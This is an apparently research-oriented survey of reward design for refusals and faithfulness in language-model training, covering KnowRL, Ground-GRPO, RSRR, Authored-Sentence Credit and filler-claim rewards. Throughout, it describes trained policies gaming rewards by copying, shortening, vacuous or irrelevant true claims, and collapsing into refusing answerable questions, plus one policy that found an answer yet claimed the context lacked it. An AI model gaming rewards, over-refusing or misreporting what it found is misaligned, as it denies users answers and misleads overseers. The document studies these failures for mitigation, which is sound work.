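*KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) gives a reward of +2 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +1 for declining. If p is the probability that the policy's answer is correct, the expected reward for answering is 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1, which exceeds 1 only when p is above two thirds. At p = 60%, the expected reward is 0.8 for answering and 1 for declining. The full reward also has terms for format and factual reasoning, which leave the threshold unchanged if they are the same whether the policy answers or declines.

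The same threshold applies in GRPO, because a refusal scores above the group's average exactly when it scores above the average attempt. With KnowRL's verdict rewards, training therefore reinforces refusals whenever fewer than two thirds of the attempts in a group are correct.

A developer can also start by choosing t, the confidence above which the model should answer, and derive the penalty for mistakes from it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty of t / (1 − t) for a mistake, so that answering raises the expected score only when the model's confidence is above t.

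| Reward | Correct | Wrong | Refusal | Answering pays when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowRL | +2 | −1 | +1 | 67% |
| TruthRL | +1 | −1 | 0 | 50% |
| TruthRL's comparison, with refusals scored as wrong | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0% |
| Confidence target of t = 0.9 | +1 | −9 | 0 | 90% |

KnowRL trains on short factual questions without a supplied context, so p depends on what the model has learned. A grader checks the facts in the model's reasoning against an external knowledge base. Any refusal earns +1, whether or not the model could have answered. With a supplied context, the policy can look for the answer there, and the grader can reward a refusal only when the context doesn't contain the answer. The threshold still matters when the evidence is hard to find or interpret.

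Ren, Qiao and colleagues reduced a 7-billion-parameter model's share of wrong answers on SimpleQA from 78.0% to 57.7%, while its refusals rose from 20.3% to 40.7%. The share of correct answers stayed at about 1.7%, so the model improved only by refusing more often. When they changed the refusal reward to −1, refusals rose early in training but later dropped as the model learned to guess.

### How training collapses into refusals

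If p is below the threshold for most questions, a policy can do well by refusing everything. Amatya and colleagues found that four of their five KnowRL runs collapsed in this way. The table shows the share of refusals at three points in training. Some runs began with supervised tuning. The learning rate, which controls the size of each update, is ten times as high in the released settings as in the paper.

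| Settings | Supervised first stage | First fifth of training | Middle fifth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | Yes | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Paper | No | 7.2% | 33.7% | 96.8% |
| Paper, with an error in the fact reward corrected | No | 7.4% | 82.2% | 98.3% |
| Released | No | 65.2% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Released | Yes | 0.9% | 85.2% | 98.4% |

Only the run with both the supervised stage and the lower learning rate avoided the collapse, but its average reward was about −0.64, less than a refusal would have earned. The supervised stage had already cut refusals from 22.7% to 3.7% on a set of 300 questions. The run may have stayed stable because the policy rarely refused, rather than because it had learned when to refuse.

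Even a small reward for refusing can lead a model to refuse almost every question. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a model that runs its own searches, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.05 for a refusal. Under these rewards, answering has a higher expected reward than refusing whenever the chance of being correct exceeds 5%. The model reached 49.3% accuracy when trained without the refusal reward, but with it, the model refused 99.9% of questions. They point out that refusing is much easier than a search with several steps. GRPO's normalization probably contributes, because in a group with one refusal and seven wrong answers, the refusal gets an advantage of +2.65 whether its reward is 0.05 or 1.

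The collapse did not occur after a supervised first stage, but a fixed refusal reward still reduced accuracy. Zhang and colleagues therefore set the reward separately for each question. They estimate how often a model trained without refusals gets the question right, and use

base refusal reward = 1 − p^γ

where γ, between 0 and 1, controls how strongly the reward encourages attempts. With γ = 0.2, a refusal earns about 0.45 on a question the model gets right 5% of the time and 0.04 on one it gets right 80% of the time. The reward also falls when a batch contains more refusals than expected, and rises when it contains fewer.

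After the supervised stage, this method raised accuracy on attempted questions from 55.9% to 66.2% but lowered accuracy on all questions from 55.2% to 52.9%. A fixed reward of 0.2 gave similar accuracy on attempted questions (64.9%) but lower accuracy on all questions (48.8%).

### Training on answerable and unanswerable contexts

A reward can also include a separate score for whether the policy was right to answer. *GRACE*, a training method by Zhao and colleagues (2026) with the same name as the benchmark for reasoning steps, gives 0 for an incorrect format and 0.5 for a wrong decision about whether the evidence is sufficient. A correct decision earns 1.5, plus credit for the quoted evidence and the answer if the decision was to answer. After warning that the evidence is insufficient, the policy may still offer an answer from memory, but the grader ignores that answer.

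In half of the training contexts, passages from several search systems replace the supporting ones, so that the model cannot identify unanswerable questions by irrelevance alone. On questions about scientific papers, training raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's success on unanswerable questions from 42.2% to 74.9% but lowered its accuracy on answerable ones from 78.8% to 74.3%.

The same tests show why a developer needs to report accuracy on both answerable and unanswerable questions. On another dataset, one competing method handled 96.6% of unanswerable questions correctly but only 11.5% of answerable ones. Another, whose reward did not allow for missing evidence, got 87.8% of the answerable questions right and none of the unanswerable ones.

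### Ground-GRPO: answers first, refusals second

In *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards*, Sim, Pala and colleagues (2025) train a model to answer questions before training it to refuse. The first stage of their method, Ground-GRPO, uses 300 answerable questions. Each statement that contains a known correct answer earns 0.5. It gains another 0.5 if an entailment model finds that the cited documents support it, and loses 0.5 if they don't. Correctly formatted outputs earn extra points.

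The second stage uses 3,000 questions, half of them unanswerable. On an unanswerable question, a refusal earns up to 1, depending on how closely it matches a standard wording, and any other response earns only the format points. On an answerable question, not refusing earns 0.5 on top of the first-stage rewards. If a policy would give one correct, well-cited statement on an answerable question, answering therefore maximizes its expected reward when there is at least a 40% chance that the context contains the answer. If it would get nothing right, the threshold is 67%.

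The test questions come from ASQA (short factual answers), QAMPARI (lists of answers) and ELI5 (long explanations). Trust-Score, the main measure, averages separate scores for correct answers, appropriate refusals and citations. The table shows results after Ground-GRPO training for models that do not write out their reasoning first.

| | ASQA: answered / Trust-Score | QAMPARI: answered / Trust-Score | ELI5: answered / Trust-Score |
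|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that are answerable | 64.4% | 29.5% | 20.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.8% / 68.8 | 52.5% / 44.0 | 34.2% / 54.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 99.6% / 55.5 | 99.8% / 14.9 | 98.2% / 25.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% / 54.5 | 100% / 14.6 | 100% / 24.4 |

Only the larger Qwen3 model learned to refuse. The Llama model refused almost every question before training, answering 1% to 4% of them, and refused none afterward. A possible reason is that the first stage rewards only answers, which could leave too few refusals for the second stage to reinforce.

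Ground-GRPO raised Trust-Scores by an average of 11.5 points for models that reason before answering, compared with 7.0 points for the others. Across the three datasets, training in two stages gave Trust-Scores 6.8% higher than the second stage alone and 12.5% higher than the first stage alone. The score for appropriate refusals improved most, by 15.8%.

The citation penalty also affected refusals. Without it, the Qwen3 models answered nearly every question, because even a badly cited answer could earn some reward. The policies also sometimes refused after finding the answer. In one case, a policy identified Josef Bican in its reasoning as football's top scorer, with 805 goals, but then responded that the search results contained no answer. Adding a reward for agreement between the reasoning and the decision to answer or refuse made the two more consistent, but lowered Trust-Score by 1.2%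 on average.

### RSRR: using relevance to limit refusals

Rajapakse and de Rijke (2026), in *Reward Shaping for Robust Refusal in Small Language Models*, combine a refusal reward with a relevance reward. They train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with PPO, an older algorithm that compares each answer with a learned estimate of the expected reward instead of a group average. Their reward, RSRR, has five parts:

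- **Relevance:** a ranking model's score for the policy's reasoning, minus its score for the most relevant document.
- **General quality:** the score of a separate reward model, with a weight of 0.8.
- **Correctness:** a bonus for the right answer and an equal penalty for a wrong one, growing from 3 to 7 points during training. The right answer to an unanswerable question is the code NO-RES.
- **Format:** plus or minus 1.
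- **Drift:** a penalty for moving away from the original model.

Averaged over four datasets, the trained model correctly refused 90.3% of unanswerable questions, up from 62.7%. Rajapakse and de Rijke report a relative gain of 43.3%. But the model also wrongly refused more answerable questions, 28.2% compared with 9.9% before training. On StrategyQA, which requires implicit reasoning, it wrongly refused 54.6% of answerable questions.

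The relevance reward did not cause the gain in correct refusals, since the model correctly refused even more often without it (94.6%). But without it, the model also wrongly refused 35.9% of answerable questions. The reward therefore made the model more willing to answer, and overall accuracy on answerable questions was higher with it (54.4%) than without it (48.5%).

The correctness term may explain the remaining wrong refusals. It penalizes a wrong refusal and a wrong answer equally, so the policy maximizes its expected reward by choosing whichever response is more likely to be right. If the policy correctly answers 35% of the answerable questions it attempts, refusing has the higher expected reward unless it estimates at least a 74% probability that the context contains the answer.

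### When the context answers only part of the question

Suppose the user asks why revenue fell and what the company expects next year, but the report explains only the fall. If the developer labels the question unanswerable, the policy gets the refusal reward for withholding an explanation that the report supports. If the developer labels it answerable, the policy gets no reward for saying that the forecast is missing.

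Scoring each part separately avoids this problem. A supported answer to the first part and a refusal on the second could each earn 1. If every other response to a part earns 0, refusing both parts averages 0.5, and so does giving the supported explanation with an invented forecast. Scoring the invented forecast −1 instead lowers that response's average to 0, below that of a complete refusal. Sim and colleagues take a related approach to measuring correctness. They count only the expected claims that the documents support, so an answer isn't penalized for omitting the others.

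Models are also less likely to refuse when a page contains partial evidence than when it contains nothing relevant. *CLADE* (2026) tested pages that give only the broader category that the answer belongs to, such as one saying that a drug treats pneumonia when the question requires a specific type. A page with no relevant information raised refusals by 28.5 percentage points compared with having no page, while a page with only the category raised them by 14.7.

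Mohammadi scored each part of three-part questions in a small test with 30 cases. When the instructions did not restrict the models to the supplied material, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims for 71% of the parts that the material did not cover, and Llama 3.1 8B did so for 90%. Adding a sentence that told them to use only the material and to say when it did not cover a part reduced these figures to 0% and 6%. With that sentence, Llama also withheld 7% of the answers that the material contained.

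Most of the remaining errors made the material sound more certain than it was. For example, "most programmes require 6.5" became a flat statement that the required score is 6.5. Claude Haiku 4.5, as the judge, found such additions in 2% of its own answers to covered parts and 8% of Llama's. A stronger judge found them in 17% and 19% of the same answers, so a reward for partial answers could miss many of these errors.

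## Raising the faithfulness score by copying, shortening and saying little

A policy can raise the share of its sentences judged to be supported without getting better at writing accurate ones. It can copy from the context, leave out the sentences most likely to fail, or write sentences that say too little for a checker to reject. Pham and colleagues found all three behaviors in models trained on this reward. They propose a replacement reward that gives credit only for sentences the model writes itself.

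### Why copying raises the score

They count a word as copied if it belongs to a run of at least five words that also appears in the passages. They count a sentence as copied if at least half of its words are copied, and as self-written otherwise.

Suppose an answer has n sentences, of which n_c are copied and n_a are self-written. If the checker supports a share s_c of the copied sentences and s_a of the self-written ones, the reward is

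R = (n_c · s_c + n_a · s_a) / n

Writing ρ for the copied share of sentences, n_c / n, gives

R = ρ · s_c + (1 − ρ) · s_a = s_a + ρ · (s_c − s_a)

If the two support rates stay fixed, the reward is linear in ρ and increases with copying whenever the checker accepts copied sentences more often than self-written ones.

The checker rejected 15.3% of self-written sentences and 4.2% of copied ones in samples from Qwen3.5-9B before training, on the short factual questions of ASQA. With s_a at 0.847 and s_c at 0.958, the expected reward rises from 0.847 with no copying to about 0.90 when half the sentences are copied and 0.958 when all of them are. In a five-sentence answer, replacing one self-written sentence with a copied one adds about 0.02. After GRPO's rescaling, even this small gain can determine which answers training reinforces. On the long explanations of ELI5, the rejection rates were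 23.9% and 3.0%, so copying raised the expected reward almost twice as much.

The gap partly reflects a real difference in faithfulness. In RAGTruth, a collection of model answers in which people marked the errors, 12.2% of the sentences the models wrote themselves contained an error, compared with 1.9% of the sentences they copied. But copied sentences get their accuracy from the source, so rewarding them does little to teach the policy to make accurate statements of its own.

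Summarization researchers noticed the same pattern earlier. *FEQA* (2020) observed that systems that select whole sentences from an article are largely faithful because they copy, and that models make errors more often as they rewrite more. In *Faithful or Extractive?* (2021), Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues tested whether methods meant to improve faithfulness did more than increase copying. They sorted training summaries into four groups by the share of words taken from the source, then tuned a separate model on each group without trying to make it more faithful.

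On a headline-writing task, the model from the least extractive group took 50% of its words from the article, and human raters scored it 72% for faithfulness. The model from the most extractive group took 87% of its words from the article and scored 89%. Two published methods for improving faithfulness beat an ordinary baseline, but they did not consistently beat these simple models when both copied equally. A developer can apply the same check to reinforcement learning by comparing the faithfulness of policies that copy equally.

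### What the trained models did

Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B to raise the supported share in several ways. The table shows the results on ASQA, in percent except for answer length. The vacuous column shows the share of supported, self-written sentences that the checker also accepts from the question alone. The last column shows the rate at which answers contain the expected facts.

| Training | Reward | Words copied | Words per answer | Vacuous | Refusals | Expected facts |
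|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8 | 74 | 21.5 | 6.1 | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8 | 14 | 18.1 | 0.0 | 27.6 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2 | 60 | 28.5 | 14.7 | 41.8 |
| GRPO with a copy penalty | 92.0 | 11.8 | 37 | 67.4 | 64.5 | 20.2 |
| DPO | 94.6 | 53.4 | 56 | 16.9 | 1.7 | 41.8 |
| DPO, pairs matched for copying | 90.4 | 44.9 | 60 | 21.5 | 6.1 | 43.8 |

After plain GRPO training, 81% of the answers contained no sentence that the policy had written itself, up from 15%. Copying alone probably does not explain the reward of 98.9%, because fully copied answers would average only about 95.8% at the original support rates. The answers also shrank to less than a fifth of their original length, mostly in the first quarter of training.

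Shortening an answer raises its expected faithfulness score when the policy drops the sentences least likely to be supported. If four sentences have a 98%, 95%, 80% and 50% chance of being supported, the expected share of supported sentences is 81%. Without the last two, it is 96.5%. Dropping sentences at random would leave the expected share unchanged. The dropped sentences may well contain what the user wanted, since specific details are easier to get wrong than general statements. In the summarization experiments of Roit and colleagues, the smallest model learned to write summaries half as long as the references.

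Length can also distort comparisons between models not trained on the score. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) tested a system on 50 questions, using three prompts that differed only in the answer length they requested. The concise answers had higher raw faithfulness scores than the detailed ones, but the detailed answers scored higher after a statistical adjustment for length.

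Under plain GRPO, Llama-3.1-8B instead raised the reward by settling on a template whose most frequent sentences were "A film was made." and "A song was released." The reward reached 99.8%, but the answers contained only 0.5% of the expected facts. They copied just 4.6% of their words, so a developer who monitored only the reward and copying would have missed the failure.

The DPO results show that copying can increase even when the training pairs do not directly favor it. In one version, the two answers in each pair were copied from the passages to almost the same degree but differed in how well the passages supported them. The model still copied more than it had before training, though less than when it was trained on ordinary pairs.

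### Why the two penalties failed

With a KL penalty of strength β on drift from the original model, the policy that maximizes the objective gives an answer y a probability proportional to

π_ref(y) · exp(R(y) / β)

where π_ref(y) is the answer's probability under the original model. Pham and colleagues used β = 0.04. At that strength, an extra 0.1 of reward makes an answer about 12 times as probable relative to another, whether the extra reward came from better writing or from a shortcut. At β = 0.4 the factor is only 1.3, but genuine improvements would be held back just as much. In practice the penalty kept copying at its original level, while refusals more than doubled and answers became shorter and emptier. The argument that no other strength would solve the problem rests on the formula, since they trained only with β at 0 and 0.04.

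The copy penalty subtracts λ times the share of copied words from the reward. λ was set to the gap between the two support rates, measured on the model's own sampled answers to the training questions, so that copying would no longer raise the reward. For Qwen3.5-9B this gap was 0.071. The penalty reduced copying, but the model then refused 64.5% of the questions.

A typical refusal was "The provided passages do not contain the answer to this question." It copies nothing, and the checker must have accepted most such sentences, because the average reward was 92% even though nearly two thirds of the answers were refusals. Across all the models and question collections in the study, 47.2% of the refusals under the copy penalty were wrong, because the passages answered the question at least in part.

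GRPO makes these problems worse because it assigns a single advantage to each answer. Pham and colleagues measured this on samples from untrained models, excluding answers that scored exactly their group's average. GRPO would have reinforced 75.5% of the supported, informative, self-written sentences, but also 72.0% of the copied sentences and 58.8% of the vacuous ones. The rate was much lower only for unsupported self-written sentences, at 20.7%.

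### Authored-Sentence Credit

Their alternative, Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC), changes both what earns a reward and what GRPO compares. Each sentence s gets the credit

r_s = [not copied] · [not vacuous] · φ(p_s)

Each bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The copy test uses the five-word matches described above. The vacuity test checks the sentence against the question alone, with the usual threshold of 0.5. The last factor is the graded credit φ introduced earlier, which is 0 for unsupported sentences.

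ASC then pools the sentences of all the answers in a group and computes an advantage for each one:

a_s = (r_s − mean credit of all sentences) / standard deviation of those credits

The table applies this to two made-up answers about why a company's revenue fell. The checker marks all of the first answer and half of the second as supported.

| Answer | Sentence | Support probability | ASC credit | GRPO advantage | ASC advantage |
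|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A sentence copied from the annual report | 0.99 | 0 | +1.00 | −0.82 |
| 1 | The company's revenue fell last year. | 0.98 | 0 | +1.00 | −0.82 |
| 1 | A strike at one plant cut production. | 0.93 | 0.90 | +1.00 | +1.16 |
| 2 | The company lost a large customer. | 0.97 | 0.96 | −1.00 | +1.29 |
| 2 | A competitor's price cuts took away sales. | 0.04 | 0 | −1.00 | −0.82 |

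GRPO reinforces the copied sentence and the restatement of the question, and it discourages the accurate sentence about the customer because an invented one follows it. ASC reinforces only the two informative sentences. A sentence that fails any test gets the lowest advantage in its group, and that advantage is negative if any other sentence receives credit. The token that ends an answer gets an advantage of zero, so ASC does not directly reward stopping early.

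The method needs one extra checker call for each self-written sentence but no additional model. *BALTO* (2026) assigns credit more finely, to individual tokens. It penalizes the tokens of unsupported facts and rewards those of supported facts to compensate, so that the two balance within each answer. However, it sorts tokens only by whether they are faithful, so it does not distinguish a copied fact from one in the policy's own words.

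### Results in 20 settings

Pham and colleagues trained four models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on questions from ASQA and RAGTruth. They tested each model on those two collections and three others not used in training. A held-out judge, Gemma-4-31B, decided which self-written sentences were errors. The table gives averages over the five collections for Qwen3.5-9B. The "sentence reward" also compares sentences with one another, but it gives every supported sentence equal credit, including copied and vacuous ones.

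| Training | Errors in self-written sentences | Supported self-written sentences per answer | Words copied | Vacuous | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 2.2 | 28.1% | 27.9% | 4.9% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 3.9% | 2.0 | 27.2% | 32.2% | 23.3% |
| GRPO with a copy penalty | 0.9% | 1.2 | 6.2% | 82.3% | 79.7% |
| Sentence reward | 3.1% | 2.2 | 30.9% | 25.7% | 11.8% |
| ASC | 2.9% | 3.0 | 22.2% | 13.3% | 0.2% |

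With the copy penalty, the model has by far the lowest error rate because it makes hardly any claims, so an error rate needs to be read together with the amount of supported content. ASC improved both in all 20 settings, lowering the error rate by a median of 38% and raising the number of supported self-written sentences by a median of 46%. The reduction in errors was statistically significant in 14 settings. ASC also reduced copying, vacuous sentences and refusals in every setting.

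The other three methods cut the error rate by medians of 31% to 36%, but nearly always with a shortcut. Pham and colleagues count a shortcut when copying, vacuous sentences or refusals rise by more than 3 points, or when answers lose more than 15% of their words. By this rule, the three methods used a shortcut in 55 of 60 cases. The count drops to 29 if the 3-point limit is raised to 10. With the sentence reward, for instance, copying rose by a median of only 3.8 points over the original model.

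The improvement in whole answers is less clear. Two judges compared ASC's answers with the original model's, and ASC won 51.0% and 49.1% of the comparisons, counting ties as half. The sentence reward did almost as well, at 49.5% and 48.0%, while the copy penalty won only about a third. Two human annotators preferred ASC's answer in 22 of 75 pairs and the original model's in 12, and the rest were ties. With so few decided pairs, that difference could be due to chance.

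The human evidence on errors is stronger. For each of 250 ELI5 questions, the annotators checked one random self-written sentence from Llama-3.1-8B before training and one after ASC, without knowing which was which. They found 33.2% of the original sentences unsupported and 24.8% of ASC's. This confirms the improvement, but the relative reduction of 25% is smaller than the 38% under the automatic judge for the same model and collection.

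In the Qwen3.5-9B run, removing ASC's copy test raised copying from 22.2% to 33.3%, above the original model's level. Removing the vacuity test raised the share of vacuous sentences from 13.3% to 19.1%. It also raised the error rate on questions from experts from 3.7% to 7.5%, though the error rate fell slightly on two other collections. Giving each answer a single advantage, as GRPO does, raised the error rate on four of the five collections. That version also added up the credits in an answer instead of comparing sentences, which favors longer answers and may explain why it produced slightly more supported sentences than ASC.

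### What ASC leaves open

The copy test only detects matching words. Suppose the annual report states, "The loss of our largest customer reduced sales by 12% during the year." A policy could write, "Losing its largest customer cut sales by 12% over the year." The two sentences share no run of five words, so the test counts the second as entirely self-written. The trained models showed little sign of exploiting this. They wrote fewer close paraphrases than the original models in 17 of the 20 settings, and fewer sentences just below the copying threshold. A more capable policy, or one trained for longer, might still learn to do so.

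ASC also discourages correct refusals. The original models refused 575 questions, and the judge found that the passages did not answer 85.4% of them. After training, the models attempted most of the questions they had been right to refuse. The judge usually preferred the original refusals to these attempts, which won only 32.3% of 181 comparisons. Yet only 5.5% of the trained models' self-written sentences on these questions were errors, so they must mostly have written supported statements that did not answer the question. Pham and colleagues suggest combining ASC with a separate reward for justified refusals.

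The largest model tested had 9 billion parameters, so it is also uncertain how well the results carry over to larger models. Each competing method had only one training run per model, so some differences between methods may be due to chance. ASC had two runs on one Qwen model and three on the other, and every run produced a lower error rate than the original model on every collection.

### The case for copying

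Some users want the source's exact words. A lawyer who asks what a contract says about termination may need the clause itself, because a paraphrase could change its legal meaning. ASC would give that clause no credit and train the policy not to quote it. Pham and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary faithfulness rewards already suit applications that need quotations.

A quotation is also easy to verify. *Verifiable by Design* (Zhang, Marone and colleagues, 2024) trains models to quote from trusted sources in their pre-training data, using a fast search that checks whether a passage appears there word for word. The training increased quoting by up to 130% while maintaining response quality. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (2024) treats quoting and rewriting as distinct options for a product, partly because they differ in how much work users must do to verify an answer.

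Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, go further by training models to copy more. They noticed that among six models answering the same RAGTruth questions, those that copied more tended to make fewer unsupported statements. Their method first generates answers with different amounts of copying. One prompt selects relevant sentences and puts them in order, another adds short transitions, and a third has a writer and a reviewer revise the answer until it copies enough. Filters then remove answers that are unfaithful, irrelevant or hard to read, and a judge ranks the rest.

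DPO then trains the model on the resulting pairs. When the correct short answer is known, the program adds it to the best copying answer and adds wrong answers to the other copying answers. The procedure needs only 365 questions with their contexts.

On FaithEval, which tests models on passages that contradict common knowledge, the trained Llama-3-8B gave the passage's answer 92.8% of the time. The best competing method reached 80.2% with 18,000 training examples. Accuracy also improved with unaltered passages. On two harder sets of questions that require several reasoning steps, average accuracy across three models rose from 84.5% to 94.4%.

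Two details limit what these results show about copying. First, Long and colleagues took 241 of the 365 training examples from FaithEval itself, although they tested on its remaining questions. Second, most of the improvement disappeared when they left out the step that adds correct and wrong answers, and accuracy often fell close to the untrained model's. Training without the copying answers also gave worse results than the full method, so copying seems to help when combined with a signal for correctness.

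Results from Long and colleagues also show the difference between selective and indiscriminate copying. CoCoLex, a competing method that favors words from the context, took 98.9% of its words from the passages, but only 17.9% of its responses contained the expected FaithEval answer. Their own model took 84.4% of its words from the passages, and 37.2% of its responses contained the expected answer.

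Copying helps most when the context states the answer directly. It raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 75.5% to 86.9% on medical questions for which experts had found the evidence clear. Where the experts had initially disagreed, accuracy rose only from 48.9% to 51.3%, and another Llama model became slightly less accurate. Long and colleagues note that such questions may have no passage that settles them. They also warn that copying reproduces any errors or bias in the source and that their method assumes the context contains enough information to answer.

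These findings are compatible with those of Pham and colleagues, because both groups found copied text more faithful than rewritten text. However, Long and colleagues select for copying together with relevance, readability and, where possible, a correct answer, whereas the supported share rewards copying without checking for any of these. A developer who wants quotations could therefore keep ASC's vacuity test and sentence-level comparison but drop its copy test. In the Qwen3.5-9B run without the copy test, a third of the words were copied, but only 11.2% of the supported self-written sentences were vacuous, compared with 27.9% before training.

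## Raising the score with true claims that do not answer the question

When researchers at Meta asked a model in training who Leon Wildes is, it answered that he is an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available. It then gave many correct facts about immigration law. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues describe this case in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. The answer scored high on accuracy and detail, but the facts about immigration law are filler claims because they are not about Wildes. In an extreme case, a model could answer every question with the same accurate Wikipedia article.

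Filler makes an answer longer, whereas copying and shortening usually leave it with less content of its own. So a developer who rewards detail to stop a policy from shortening its answers can also increase the reward for filler.

### How much filler adds to the reward

The policy in these experiments answers from memory. A program called VeriScore extracts the checkable claims from an answer, runs a web search for each one and has a language model decide whether the results support it. The original program takes about two minutes per answer. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues run its steps in parallel and need less than five seconds, which makes it fast enough for training. Their reward is

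R = F / (T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · W

where T is the number of claims and F is the number that the search results support. W is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one written by the base model, and 0 otherwise. An answer that breaks the required format gets −1 instead. The first term is close to the supported share, and the added 1 avoids division by zero. The second term rewards detail, since ten correct facts would otherwise score almost as well as fifty (0.91 compared with 0.98). The third is the pairwise relevance reward described earlier. In the main version λ is 0 and μ is 0.1. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses this three-part reward as a baseline for its own method.

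VeriScore measures factuality rather than faithfulness, because it compares claims with the web instead of a supplied context. But a faithfulness checker also ignores whether a claim answers the question, so the same lesson about relevance applies. A policy that answers from an annual report can pad its answers with claims from the pension fund chapter instead of claims about immigration law. The report limits how much filler is available, but the policy can read it there instead of having to remember it.

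Adding one supported claim to an answer raises the first term by

(T + 1 − F) / ((T + 1)(T + 2))

This is always positive, so filler raises the score even when λ is 0. If the answer about Wildes contained only the claim that he is an immigration attorney, the first term would be 1/2. Adding 20 correct facts about immigration law would raise it to 21/22, or about 0.95. Losing the comparison with the base model's answer lowers the score by only 0.1.

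Filler adds most to the score when many of the other claims are wrong. An answer with 24 supported and 22 unsupported claims, about average for the untrained model, needs 13 filler claims to gain more than 0.1. An answer with 29 supported and 11 unsupported claims, about average after training, needs 22. The incentive to add filler is therefore strongest on subjects the model knows little about, where declining to answer would often be better. But a refusal contains no claims, so it gets 0 from the first two terms and at most 0.1 in total.

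### Training with and without the relevance term

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with different versions of the reward and tested each trained model on six sets of open-ended factual questions. They measured the win rate, which is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the base model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
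|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, λ = 0.01 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, λ = 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Adding the detail term to the precision reward made the answers longer and more accurate, but the resulting model had the lowest win rate of all when GPT-4o judged the answers. It wrote 8.3 more supported claims per answer and only 0.4 more unsupported ones. About 95% of the net additional claims were supported, compared with 75% of the claims written under the precision reward alone. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found that many of the additions were general statements with little bearing on the question, which are easier to get right than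 specific ones. A developer who tracked only precision and detail would have chosen this model.

The relevance term raised the win rate from 43.5% to 54.4% and lowered precision by only 1.6 points. Even with this term, rewarding detail heavily (λ = 0.1) brought the win rate back below 50%, although the number of supported claims rose to 44.2.

The win rate is an indirect measure of relevance, because a judge may also prefer an answer for its organization or style. Training also rewarded the policy for winning a similar comparison, although with a different judge, the 8-billion-parameter base model. The average covers win rates from 65.2% on LongFact to 47.1% on the difficult Factory questions. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues did no human evaluation because they considered it too expensive.

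A comparison with DPO supports their interpretation. They built the DPO training pairs from answers of similar length that differed in precision, without considering relevance. The DPO model reached 67.8% precision, almost the same as the model with the relevance term, but its win rate was only 37.8%. The model with the relevance term therefore achieved a higher win rate without losing accuracy.

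### Other experiments with rewards for accuracy

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) found the same weakness with another model, Qwen3-8B, when they rewarded it for the share of its claims that VeriScore marks as supported. The share of incorrect claims in long answers fell from 61.9% to 40.6%, but the model's AlpacaEval score for chat responses also fell, from 54.7 to 42.2. They report that the model exploited the reward by adding correct but irrelevant information and by replacing informative details with trivially true statements.

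They also tried rewarding the share of claims that the retrieved documents do not contradict. This penalizes the policy less when a search finds nothing useful. But the policy again produced correct, less relevant statements, and its AlpacaEval score fell.

Their own method scores an answer 1 if the documents do not contradict any of it, and 0 otherwise. It reduced incorrect claims to 37.5% and left the AlpacaEval score almost unchanged at 53.9. As with the all-or-nothing faithfulness reward, adding filler cannot offset an error, but short answers have an advantage. On biographies, the number of claims per answer fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims hardly changed (8.8 to 8.6). But when the penalty for drifting from the original model was weak, the policy learned to write brief, uninformative answers.

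A policy can have a low win rate because it is too cautious, not only because it has added filler. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-14B on the average truthfulness score of its claims. Precision rose on LongFact and Factory, but the model won only 36.8% and 15.3% of comparisons with the base model, respectively. Its answers to a separate set of questions based on Wikipedia covered far fewer facts than before, so excessive caution was at least part of the problem.

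Li, Wang and colleagues took a model that had already gone through supervised tuning and added a reward for the number of claims to a reward for precision. The win rate rose from 29.6% to 70.3% on LongFact and from 30.2% to 61.5% on Factory. In the Llama experiments, rewarding detail had the opposite effect. The difference may be that the tuned Qwen model had left out relevant facts it had learned, so it could add detail without filler.

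### An attempt to reproduce the result

In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published a reproducibility study of five methods for improving factuality, including the one from Meta's *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B with each method and labeled claims for both support and relevance. For every method that wrote at length, about two fifths of the long answers contained filler claims. With Meta's method, 36% of biographies contained them.

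This method's reward rose with the number of filler claims in a biography. The table shows four answers that strayed from the person in the question but still scored well on the reward's first term.

| Biography requested | What the answer mostly described | First term |
|---|---|---|
| Diego Suarez, a garden designer | Garden designers in general | 0.93 |
| Shaolin, a humorist | The Shaolin Temple in China | 0.84 |
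| Alexandre Hohagen | The origins of his first name and surname | 0.75 |
| Rangi Te Kanawa | The soprano Kiri Te Kanawa | 0.67 |

A biography that stays on topic and gets 10 of its 25 claims right, about average for this model, scores 0.38 on the first term. Even if it also wins the comparison with the base model's answer, its total is 0.48, lower than any of the four totals. The answer about Suarez includes two statements that the model has no information about him, and the facts between them score nearly the maximum.

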